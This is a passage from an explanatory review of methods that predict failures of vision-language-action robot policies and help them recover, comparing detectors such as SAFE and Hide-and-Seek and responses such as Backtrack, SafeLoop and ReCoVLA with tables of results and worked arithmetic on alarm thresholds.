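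Gu and colleagues ran simulated tests on LIBERO-10, holding out three of its ten tasks, and on SimplerEnv, which imitates the setups of two real robots. For each of those robots, they trained on three tasks and held out one. They also tested a Franka arm on 13 real tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and held out three tasks. The table gives AUROCs on the held-out tasks. The distance method has no trained network and checks whether the current features are closer to stored features from failures or from successes. The last column gives the best result from methods that measure disagreement between sampled or successive actions.

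| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Distance to stored features | Best action-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.737 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.380 |

Averaged over the four simulated settings, SAFE-MLP scored 0.780, SAFE-LSTM 0.770 and the distance method 0.739. Most of SAFE's lead comes from OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. For π0 on LIBERO-10, sampling ten actions and measuring how much the gripper command varied worked better, although the sampling makes π0 about 1.5 times slower. SAFE-MLP's results had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across different choices of held-out tasks, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

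On the real robot, SAFE-MLP scored 0.868 on tasks from its training set but only 0.642 on new ones. The best baseline, another distance measure, reached 0.603. Gu and colleagues suspect that their real tasks were too diverse for failures to share a pattern. The results therefore support a predictor for tasks with recorded failures, but are much weaker evidence for the general-purpose alarm that motivated the work.

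### What the alarm threshold guarantees

A score becomes an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. SAFE sets this threshold by functional conformal prediction, a version of conformal prediction for scores that change over time. It uses only successful rollouts that were not part of the training data. At each step the threshold is

μ_t + h w_t

where μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at that step and w_t is their typical spread. The method chooses *h* so that a share 1 − α of calibration rollouts stays below the threshold from start to end. If α is 0.15, at most 15% of new successful rollouts should trigger an alarm.

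Like UNISafe's guarantee, this one limits only false alarms, so a threshold too high for any score to reach would satisfy it. It doesn't give the probability that an alarm is right, although Gu and colleagues describe an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α". Suppose π0 succeeds in 850 of 1,000 attempts, close to its rate on LIBERO-10. With α at 0.15, up to 128 of the successes could trigger an alarm. If the predictor also catches 80% of the 150 failures, it raises 120 correct alarms, so slightly more than half of all alarms could be false.

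The guarantee also assumes that new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, which breaks this assumption. In three of their five settings, SAFE raised more false alarms than α allows. An engineer who needs the guarantee on a new task first has to collect successful rollouts of that task, and a very low α requires many of them. With standard conformal prediction, an α of 1% requires at least 99.

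### Late alarms

SAFE-MLP's running total can delay an alarm. One hundred steps at 0.1 add up to 10, while 11 steps at 0.9 add up to only 9.9, so a long uneventful rollout can score higher than a short failure. A threshold that changes over time partly corrects for this, because the totals of successful rollouts grow too. But suppose successful rollouts average 0.1 a step, and one robot has averaged 0.05 for 100 steps when it drops the carton. Its total is then 5 below average. At 0.9 a step, it needs more than six steps to catch up with the average successful rollout, and the threshold is higher still.

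Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured the delay. They asked GPT-5.2, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to watch recordings of failed rollouts and mark the first frame with an irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behaviour. Then they compared this onset with the time of the alarm, as a fraction of the rollout's length. For OpenVLA on new tasks, SAFE-MLP's alarms came 0.272 of a rollout late on average, or 136 steps in a rollout of 500. They were late in three of the four settings tested, though by only 0.052 for π0 on new tasks. For π0, SAFE-LSTM's alarms came before the onset on average, but its balanced accuracy on new tasks was only 0.609. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.)

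Gu and colleagues had reported the opposite, that SAFE-MLP detects the failures of π0 and π0-FAST before they happen. The results may disagree partly because the failures were timed differently. Gu's annotators marked the moment a person should take over. If the robot was stuck or kept missing a grasp, they waited a few seconds or a few more tries before marking it. If the robot looked fine but ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout. GPT-5.2 was told to find the earliest decisive mistake, and an earlier onset makes the same alarm look later. Four researchers checked GPT-5.2's labels on 76 rollouts and agreed in 90.7% of their ratings, but they saw its answer marked in the video, which may have made them more likely to agree.

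### Finding the failure inside a rollout

Much of a failed rollout looks normal. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and fail only when placing it in a bowl. SAFE is still trained to treat the correct grasp as part of a failure. Hide-and-Seek, a predictor by Park, Li and colleagues, uses the same rollout labels but replaces SAFE's loss with two others.

The first compares one failed rollout with one successful one:

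max(0, m − highest score in the failed rollout + highest score in the successful rollout)

The loss is zero once the failed rollout's peak score exceeds the successful rollout's by the margin *m*. The peak can occur at any step, so early steps of a failed rollout can keep low scores.

The other loss works within a failed rollout. It treats the step with the sharpest rise in score as the onset and pushes the average score from there on above the average before it, by a margin m′:

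max(0, m′ − average from the onset on + average before the onset)

Suppose a failed rollout scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. With *m* at 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3. The failed rollout's score rises most sharply at the third step. Its average is 0.15 before that step and 0.75 from then on. The second loss is zero because the difference, 0.6, is greater than *m′*, which is 0.2. Training uses only the first loss for the first 50 passes through the data, because the position of the sharpest rise means little until the scores have been partly trained.

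The table compares the two predictors on new tasks. A positive lead means that the average alarm came before the labelled onset.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP: balanced accuracy | Hide-and-Seek: balanced accuracy | SAFE-MLP: lead | Hide-and-Seek: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.775 | 0.834 | −0.272 | +0.019 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.801 | 0.892 | −0.052 | +0.052 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.641 | 0.713 | – | – |
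| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.797 | 0.914 | – | – |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 0.878 | 0.972 | – | – |

The better labels seem to matter more than the choice of network. When Park, Li and colleagues changed only the labels, giving every step the label of its whole rollout, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points for both OpenVLA and π0. Training with the first loss alone produced most of the gain. On VLABench, however, a distance method that needs no trained network reached 0.704, almost as good as Hide-and-Seek. Each real-arm result comes from one new task, with 40 rollouts in the test set.

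Early and late alarms cancel out, so the average lead can be near zero even when some alarms came far from the onset. The average also omits missed failures, which have no alarm time. A lead of 0.019 is only about ten steps in a rollout of 500, which may be enough to stop an arm but not to set down a slipping carton.

### Predictors with different data needs

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek both need recordings of the robot failing. Failures that break objects are expensive to collect, and the recordings may not include the kind of failure that happens next.

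Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid failure data by looking for two signs of trouble. The first is an unfamiliar set of features. Before deployment, they run the policy over the demonstrations used to fine-tune it and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of its last-layer features f. During a rollout, the score is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This score is a squared distance that accounts for normal variation. If a single feature averages 5 and usually varies by 1, a value of 8 scores 9. If it usually varied by 3, the same value would score 1. The random noise behind each action also affects the features, so the monitor uses the same noise sample every time.

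The second sign is a change of plan. A VLA usually executes only part of each action chunk before it computes a new one, so successive chunks overlap in time. VLA-FAIL divides the distance between the two chunks' planned gripper positions by the distance the gripper moves during the overlap. A difference of 3 centimetres scores 0.3 during a 10-centimetre movement and 1.5 during a careful 2-centimetre one. A single change of plan may be justified, so the method averages the score over time. It raises an alarm if either sign exceeds its threshold.

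Seligmann and colleagues tested π0.5 and a smaller VLA called X-VLA. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when a method catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks in LIBERO-Plus.

| Policy | Unfamiliar features | Change of plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

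Checking for changes in the policy's planned movements was more accurate than checking its internal features, and combining the two did not improve accuracy. On six real tasks with π0.5, the average scores were 0.72 for features, 0.83 for changes of plan and 0.77 for both. Adding features did speed up detection with X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, where a score for delay (0 is immediate and 1 is never) improved from 0.27 to 0.18, but it made no real difference with π0.5. An engineer who cannot access a policy's internal features could still check for changes of plan, because this requires only the planned actions.

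VLA-FAIL adds about 1% to 2% to the policy's computing time, but it needs the fine-tuning data, which a robot's owner may not have. It can also miss failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing, such as ignoring the instruction or stopping halfway.

An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times under seven kinds of change, including new lighting, camera positions and object layouts, and it still succeeded 751 times. Their method therefore detects unusual inputs and predicts failure separately. One classifier uses the first image and instruction to detect whether the input is unusual, and another identifies the kind of change. If the input is unusual, a logistic regression then estimates the risk of failure from the kind of change, statistics about the movements so far, and a running average of the policy's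 last-layer features.

Zhu and colleagues held out one of ten tasks at a time. After 60 of at most 220 actions, the AUROC was 0.850 with the internal features and 0.791 without them. The 0.850 was also higher than the AUROC of SAFE-MLP retrained on the same rollouts. But this test gave every changed rollout a risk score. In use, the first classifier would miss about 15% of unusual inputs, including 39% of changed layouts, and those rollouts would get no score.

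VLA-Scope also needs the most preparation, because someone has to record successes and failures under each kind of change. Zhu and colleagues mention an alternative by Mahato and Ren, who train linear monitors on OpenVLA's frozen features to identify the steps before a logged failure. Training these monitors requires the time of each failure as well as the outcome.

| Method | Recordings it needs | Labels it needs |
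|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successful and failed rollouts | Success or failure of each rollout |
| Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed rollouts | Success or failure of each rollout |
| VLA-FAIL | Fine-tuning demonstrations and calibration rollouts | No failure examples |
| VLA-Scope | Normal inputs, plus rollouts under each kind of change | Kind of change, and success or failure |

These methods faced different tasks, policies and measures of accuracy, so their published scores don't show which is best.

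### Failure, elapsed time or task?

A failure predictor can score well just by measuring how long a rollout lasts. In LIBERO, a successful rollout ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed one runs until time is up, so counting steps would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues prevented this in their LIBERO results by comparing the rollouts of each task at the length of the shortest one.

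In SimplerEnv and on the real robot, all rollouts of a task lasted equally long, whether or not the robot had finished. This also prevents a predictor from succeeding just by counting steps, but the predictor can still use evidence of the result. By the end of a successful rollout, for example, the lid is on the pot, and the features may reflect that. In two successful real rollouts that Gu and colleagues show, SAFE's score stopped rising once the task was complete. Recognising a finished task is useful, but it gives no warning of a failure. Zhu and colleagues' test after 60 actions is more informative, because every rollout has had the same time and most of the attempt may still remain.

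Park, Li and colleagues counted an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as correct, which favours predictors that wait. On average, failures began 40% of the way through failed OpenVLA rollouts and 48% of the way through failed π0 rollouts. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly earlier, which is too early for a predictor that mainly responds to time running out. SAFE-MLP's alarms for OpenVLA on new tasks came about two thirds of the way through, so elapsed time may have contributed to them.

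A failure predictor can also score well just by identifying the task. Suppose a robot fails at 40 of 50 attempts to stack blocks and 10 of 50 attempts to open a drawer. A predictor that gives every stacking attempt the same high score and every drawer attempt the same low score has an AUROC of 0.8 over all 100 rollouts, but 0.5 within either task. This could account for some of the performance in Gu and colleagues' LIBERO tests, which each used three new tasks, if those tasks differed in difficulty. SAFE-MLP's total can also grow larger on longer tasks, which could raise its AUROC if the robot fails more often on those tasks.

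The other tests better rule out the possibility that SAFE-MLP only recognises the task. SimplerEnv had only one new task per robot, and the real-robot data had equal numbers of successes and failures for every task, so recognising the task alone would give an AUROC of 0.5. SAFE-MLP scored above 0.5 in both, so it must have detected something about the attempt itself, even if part of that was whether the robot had finished.

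With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved. The features at that point can reflect little more than the scene and the instruction, so the predictor may have detected a difficult task or an awkward starting position. Such a warning could be a good reason to ask a person for help before starting, but it isn't evidence that the predictor can detect a problem that develops during the task, such as a slipping grip.

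A few simple controls would separate these explanations. Researchers could report the AUROC within each task, compare each predictor with a step counter and with the task's usual failure rate, and score every rollout at the same step, before any robot has finished. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar control by comparing results with and without internal features. Statistics about the robot's movements and the kind of change accounted for much of the result, and the internal features added about 6 points.

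### Why a failure predictor is not a safety critic

SAFE estimates whether the current attempt at a task will fail, not how much harm an action will cause. It normally scores only the action the policy has already chosen, so its alarms don't identify a better one.

The features change with the action the policy generates, so in principle a robot can use them to score several candidate actions. Park, Li and colleagues tried this with π0 on LIBERO-10, always executing the action chunk with the lowest failure score. Task success rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. They didn't measure violations, so the gain doesn't show that the features can be used to choose safer actions.

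A larger problem is that the label doesn't separate safe successes from unsafe ones. If the arm hits a jar while delivering the milk, SAFE's training still pushes the score down at every step, including the collision. Training therefore uses harmful successes as examples of what should not trigger an alarm. The same rollout could also end up in the calibration set, where a high score during the collision would raise the alarm threshold. An alarm for a harmless failure, meanwhile, counts as correct.

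Replacing the label would fix part of this. SAFE needs only one yes-or-no label per rollout, so an engineer could train the same network on whether a constraint violation occurred, using checks like those of Fan and colleagues. Hide-and-Seek's first loss might suit such labels well, since a violation often lasts only a moment. The resulting detector would warn of harm, but its warnings would still depend on what the policy usually does next, and training it would require recordings of violations.

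## What can a robot do after an alarm?

A failure predictor such as SAFE can flag a rollout that is going wrong, but the rollout will usually still fail unless something changes. With a frozen VLA, the robot has five kinds of response, listed here by how much an engineer has to add:

1. Stop, and perhaps ask a person for help. This needs only the alarm.
2. Back up along the path the arm has just taken and let the VLA try again. This needs a record of recent movements.
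3. Change what the VLA receives, by adding to the instruction or supplying a picture of the next goal.
4. Run a fixed repair motion, such as a scripted grasp. This needs the object's position and a motion planner.
5. Run a trained recovery policy. This needs practice on failures, usually in a simulator.

### Why the robot can't always just stop

Stopping is often the safest choice for an arm, but if the arm stops while holding a tilted bottle over a glass, the bottle keeps pouring. Stopping also ends the attempt, so a false alarm turns a success into a failure unless somebody restarts the robot.

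How much stopping the robot lowers task success depends on how often the alarm goes off. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two alarms for stopping π0 in simulation. With SAFE, task success fell only from 59.4% to 56.3%. With the paper's own hazard predictor, success was close to zero, so the predictor must have gone off at least once in nearly every rollout that would have succeeded. The same predictor works well when the robot backs up instead of stopping, because the robot can then continue after a false alarm.

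Any response other than stopping ends with the VLA back in control, so the robot must be in a state the VLA can handle. VLAs learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which contain few dropped objects or awkward arm positions. Giving the VLA more time does little on its own. When Landeg and Tambe (2026) doubled the time limit on LIBERO-10 in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, the success rates of three VLAs rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

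### Backing up and trying again

Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, moves the arm back to an earlier position, since the arm's position is the easiest part of a failure to reverse. A small network reads the VLA's internal features once per action chunk and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. As in SAFE, the only labels are the outcomes of whole rollouts. The network adds less than 1% to the VLA's parameters, but training it takes a lot of data. For π0.5, Landeg and Tambe recorded 14,000 simulated rollouts, of which 676 failed. A real arm would need almost five days to make that many attempts at half a minute each, not counting the time to reset the scene.

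When the estimate passes a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the VLA, the robot retraces its recent path for 25 to 150 steps. It reverses the arm's actual movements rather than the commanded ones, because a command to push against a table may have produced no movement. It also reverses the gripper commands, so if it backs up past a grasp, the gripper opens again. The VLA then resumes. The alarm stays off for the next 50 steps, and the robot backs up at most three times per attempt.

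Landeg and Tambe ran 2,500 attempts per VLA on LIBERO-10, with and without Backtrack. Time spent backing up counted toward the time limit.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

On three sets of shorter tasks, success changed by between −0.4 and +5.1 points. The gain also depended on the settings. With π0-FAST and a threshold of 0.90, retreats of 25 to 100 steps raised success by 7.1 points, but retreats of 50 to 150 steps, with a slightly stricter rule for ending them, raised it by only 0.8. For π0.5, the gain was 0.7 points on the test runs not used to choose the settings, compared with 1.6 over all runs.

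A second attempt may go better because the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, because the scene has changed, or because the VLA samples different actions. The experiments don't separate these causes, but they suggest that physically moving the arm back loses some of the possible gain. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, Backtrack raised SmolVLA's success rate by 2.8 points, while resetting the arm instantly to its earlier state raised it by 5.7.

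All of these tests ran in simulation and measured only task success. Backing up can do damage, since the arm may knock over something that has moved into its path. Landeg and Tambe acknowledge that contact on the way back can displace objects further, but they did not count how often this happened.

### Returning to a safe waypoint

Backtrack responds when the task is likely to fail. SafeLoop responds to a forecast of harm, so it comes closer to a safety critic. Lou and colleagues distinguish hazards to the robot's body (collisions, getting stuck, uncontrolled motion) from hazards to objects (drops, toppling, disturbing things that are not part of the task). For each kind, a predictor outputs two numbers. One is the probability of a hazard within the next τ steps, and the other is the time until it happens:

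Δ = min(steps until the hazard, τ) / τ

If τ is 40, a hazard 10 steps away has a Δ of 0.25, and Δ is 1 when no hazard is coming. The predictor, a small network on top of a frozen vision-language model, receives the last three camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and the VLA's proposed action.

About once a second, another network, the decider, uses the recent forecasts to choose whether to continue, save the current arm position as a safe waypoint, or return to a saved one. To return, the robot picks the saved position with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path to it. If it finds none, it doesn't go back. The decider first learns to imitate a rule with fixed thresholds, then trains by PPO in simulation, with a reward for completing the task and penalties for hazards and needless interventions.

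The table gives results for π0 on 24 simulated tasks, with 384 rollouts per method.

| Method | Task success | Rollouts with a body hazard | Rollouts with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then back up | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop's predictor, then draw a new action | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SafeLoop with fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
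| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

SafeLoop removed about three quarters of the hazards but hardly changed task success. So either most of π0's failures had other causes, or the robot avoided the hazard and then failed anyway. Measuring only task success would have missed the reduction in hazards.

Drawing a new action without moving the arm more than halved object hazards but reduced body hazards much less. Lou and colleagues explain that an arm wedged against something often can't free itself with a new action from the same position. SAFE did well on body hazards, but its score often rose only after an object had fallen. SafeLoop has a small advantage over SAFE with backing up. It had object hazards in about 26 rollouts, compared with 38 for SAFE with backing up, but SAFE had slightly fewer body hazards.

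Backing up works less well when the predictor is poor. When Lou and colleagues gave SafeLoop's predictor one image instead of three, success fell to 43.7% and hazards roughly tripled.

The simulated results may also somewhat overstate how well SafeLoop works. When the simulated arm can't return by moving its joints, the simulator restores an earlier state directly, and Lou and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also ran 25 rollouts on each of three tasks with a pair of real arms, which can't be reset this way. After they retrained the predictor on labelled real images, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% and kept success at the baseline level.

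### A new prompt or a new picture

Backing up moves the arm but doesn't change the VLA's instruction. *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2027) leaves the arm where it is and adds a recovery prompt to the instruction. A small network reads recent images, joint positions and actions, and estimates the risk of failure and the stage of the task, such as grasping or placing. If the risk stays high for four checks in a row, the robot discards its planned actions and gives the VLA, π0.5, a prompt suited to that stage. The robot then returns to the original instruction.

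In simulation, with noise in the actions and both the object and its destination shifted by 10 centimetres, the success rate rose from about 71% to 80.2%. Without any disturbance, it barely changed (93.7% to 94.1%). On a real robot, it rose from 82.5% to 88.3% over 120 trials, a difference of seven trials that could be due to chance.

It isn't clear that the added prompt caused the improvement. During recovery, the robot also replans every three actions instead of every five, and it can take up to 100 recovery actions, apparently on top of its normal limit of 280 steps. Song and colleagues did not test the same interruption without the prompt.

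Some VLAs also predict an image of the near future and choose actions that lead towards it. An image predicted after something has gone wrong may be unreliable too. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the VLA therefore predicts a series of milestone images before the robot starts to move. After a disturbance, a trained selector picks one of up to five milestones near the current point in the task, and the VLA uses it as a fixed visual goal.

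Shin and colleagues disturbed simulated attempts by shifting the gripper, shifting the object or laying the object on its side. Recovery raised success from 56.3% to 74.0% when it began exactly at the disturbance. When the robot had to detect the problem from its own movements, success was 64.4%, so detection errors removed more than half of the gain. With the timing still given but images from earlier in the same attempt used as goals, success was 62.3%. They excluded failures that the robot could not undo.

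### Fixed repairs

A new goal doesn't help if the robot can't see the object, and a retry from an earlier position may miss an object that has moved. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds two scripted repairs for these cases. One moves the camera to a better view and queries the VLA for a new action chunk. The other locates the object, plans a path to it and closes the gripper.

ForkCast considers repairs before each new action chunk, without using an alarm. A world model predicts the outcome of continuing and of each available repair, and the robot takes the option with the most predicted progress. In 60 simulated episodes where the object slipped or a pillar hid it from view, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 30.0%. Always using the scripted grasp gave 21.7%, but with so few episodes, the difference between 21.7% and 30.0% could be due to chance.

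Simulating every option exactly before choosing one reached only 31.7%, so the repairs limited the result more than the choice among them did. This fits Bolla's finding that simple fallback motions provided most of the exact-simulator filter's safety gain. ForkCast is also slow, since each decision takes about 1.4 seconds, plus the time to move the camera and compare views.

### A recovery policy for each kind of failure

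A scripted grasp can't close a toolbox lid or move broccoli out of the wrong bowl. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, train a separate recovery policy for each known kind of failure. They first run a frozen π0.5 in simulation and have a vision-language model sort its failures into categories, such as a dropped can or an open lid. For each category, they restart the simulator from that failure and train a residual policy by PPO. This policy reads π0.5's internal features and outputs a correction aᵣ, which the robot adds to π0.5's own action a_b:

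a = a_b + aᵣ

The vision-language model also selects which kinds of progress to reward, from a list that includes reaching, grasping, placing and closing. A fixed program turns the selection into a reward and adds gates, which switch on each part of the reward only when the task reaches that step. If broccoli has fallen onto the table, the robot gets no reward for progress towards the dish until it has grasped the broccoli. Otherwise the policy could earn reward by pushing the broccoli across the table.

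Hu and colleagues tested the method on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. They ran 20 trials each of packing a toolbox, sorting vegetables and throwing away cans. They transferred the recovery policies from simulation to the real robot without further training.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| One correction policy per task | 40.0% | 26.7% |
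| One per failure type, no gates | 48.3% | 40.0% |
| One per failure type, with gates | 66.7% | 61.7% |

On the real robot, the vision-language model is given five images taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognises a known failure with enough confidence, the matching recovery policy takes over the corrections. It correctly classified 84.6% of the 117 real failures of known types in these trials, a figure that doesn't account for false alarms. If the failure type is unknown, the VLA continues without a recovery policy.

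Images taken 15 seconds apart can show that a can was left on the table, but they are too infrequent to catch one as it falls. ReCoVLA is therefore suited to repairing mistakes rather than preventing harm. Hu and colleagues ended any trial in which the robot hit its surroundings or the wrong object, but they don't report how often that happened.

### What the tests include

A recovery method can look better than it is if the experimenters tell the robot when to recover. Only SafeLoop's tests both include the detector's mistakes and count harm.

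| System | Are detection mistakes included? | Is harm counted? | Trials on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack | Yes | No | None |
| SafeLoop | Yes | Yes | 25 on each of three tasks |
| VLA-Corrector | Yes | No | 40 on each of three tasks |
| Back to the Familiar Future | Only in the 64.4% result | No | 90 in total |
| ForkCast | It has no detector, but wrong choices count | No | 30 in each of four settings |
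| ReCoVLA | Yes, on the real robot | No | 20 on each of three tasks |

### When does an alarm pay?

Whether a recovery method raises the success rate depends on how often the robot fails without it. Landeg and Tambe write the change in the success rate as

cF − bS

where F and S are the shares of rollouts that fail and succeed without help, c is the share of failures that the method repairs, and b is the share of successes that it ruins. Both c and b depend on the detector and the response:

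c = share of failures caught × share of those repaired

b = false-alarm rate × share of interrupted successes ruined

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of good rollouts, and the robot recovers from 75% of the failures caught. (Song and colleagues report a recovery rate of 75.0% in their logs.) The table shows the results for 1,000 rollouts.

| | Robot fails 10% of the time | Robot fails 2% of the time |
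|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 20 |
| Failures caught | 90 | 18 |
| Failures repaired | 67.5 | 13.5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of false alarms that may ruin a rollout before recovery stops paying | 75% | 14% |

For the robot that fails 10% of the time, recovery helps as long as false alarms ruin fewer than 75% of the good rollouts they interrupt (67.5 / 90). At a 2% failure rate, with the same detector and repairs, the limit falls to about 14% (13.5 / 98). If the robot repairs only half as many of the failures it catches, both limits halve.

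Backtrack's results with π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 roughly indicate the real figure. The robot backed up in 33.7% of attempts, but only 14.7% failed without Backtrack, so more than half of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded anyway. Success still rose by 7.1 points. Backtrack therefore ruined at most 7.6% of all attempts, or about 40% of those it interrupted needlessly, and it ruined that many only if it repaired every attempt that would have failed. That would be acceptable for the first robot in the table but not necessarily for the second.

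A better policy therefore needs a stricter alarm threshold. In a test of Backtrack's detector for π0.5, a threshold of 0.90 caught 96% of failures with a 6.1% false-alarm rate, and a threshold of 0.99 caught 80% with a 2.0% rate. If π0.5 fails 2% of the time, the robot repairs 75% of the failures it catches, and 30% of false alarms ruin the rollout, the lower threshold reduces success by about 0.4 percentage points, while the higher one raises it by about 0.6.

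The same arithmetic applies to asking a person for help. With the detector in the table, a robot that fails 10% of the time would call for help 180 times in 1,000 rollouts, and half of those calls would be unnecessary. At a 2% failure rate, it would call 116 times, 98 of them unnecessarily. An operator who gets about five false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all of them.

The formula leaves out harm, so it alone would never favour stopping, which repairs nothing. But stopping can reduce harm. When Lou and colleagues stopped π0 at SAFE's alarms, the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, while the share of rollouts in which an object was dropped, toppled or disturbed fell by 19.5 points, or about six fewer such rollouts for each success lost. That trade is worth making when the objects break easily, as glasses do, but perhaps not when they are sponges.

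### What is gained and lost by leaving the VLA alone?

Unlike *Recovery RL*, the systems in this section leave the task policy unchanged, which preserves what it has already learned. Shin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning their VLA on a limited set of recovery rollouts, using three different methods. Success on ordinary LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 93.2% to between 66% and 79%, and it also fell on the disturbed tasks that the training was meant to improve. More data or a gentler fine-tuning method might have avoided these drops.

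An add-on can also work with several VLAs. Wen and colleagues trained ForkCast with π0.5 and then used it unchanged with two other VLAs, whose success on the disturbed tasks rose from 5.0% to 23.3% and from 0% to 21.7%. SafeLoop needs only the VLA's proposed actions, but Backtrack and ReCoVLA also need access to the VLA's internal features.

The main drawback is that the VLA never learns from interruptions. Relabelling made takeovers rare in *Recovery RL*, but a frozen VLA keeps the same flaws on every attempt. If it makes the same mistake each time it reaches a certain position, returning it to that position won't help, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may repeat.

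The alarm and the response may also be designed for different goals. The goals match in *Recovery RL*, where the recovery policy is trained to lower the score of the critic that activates it, and both keep learning from what the robot does next. Backtrack's detector learned only from rollouts in which the robot never backed up, and nothing checks whether the way back is safe. ReCoVLA's recovery policies are trained to make progress on the task, with no penalty for harm. SafeLoop is closer to *Recovery RL* because its decider is trained with a penalty for hazards, but the decider can only choose when to save a position and when to go back.

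An engineer could train a critic and a recovery policy together around a frozen VLA, but none of these studies tests that combination. The nearest comparison is a version of SafeLoop's decider that learned by reinforcement learning without a separate hazard predictor. It did worse than SafeLoop on all three measures, with 53.9% success, body hazards in 7.0% of rollouts and object hazards in 9.1%. Lou and colleagues report that it worked well on tasks like those it had trained on but got worse on unfamiliar ones.
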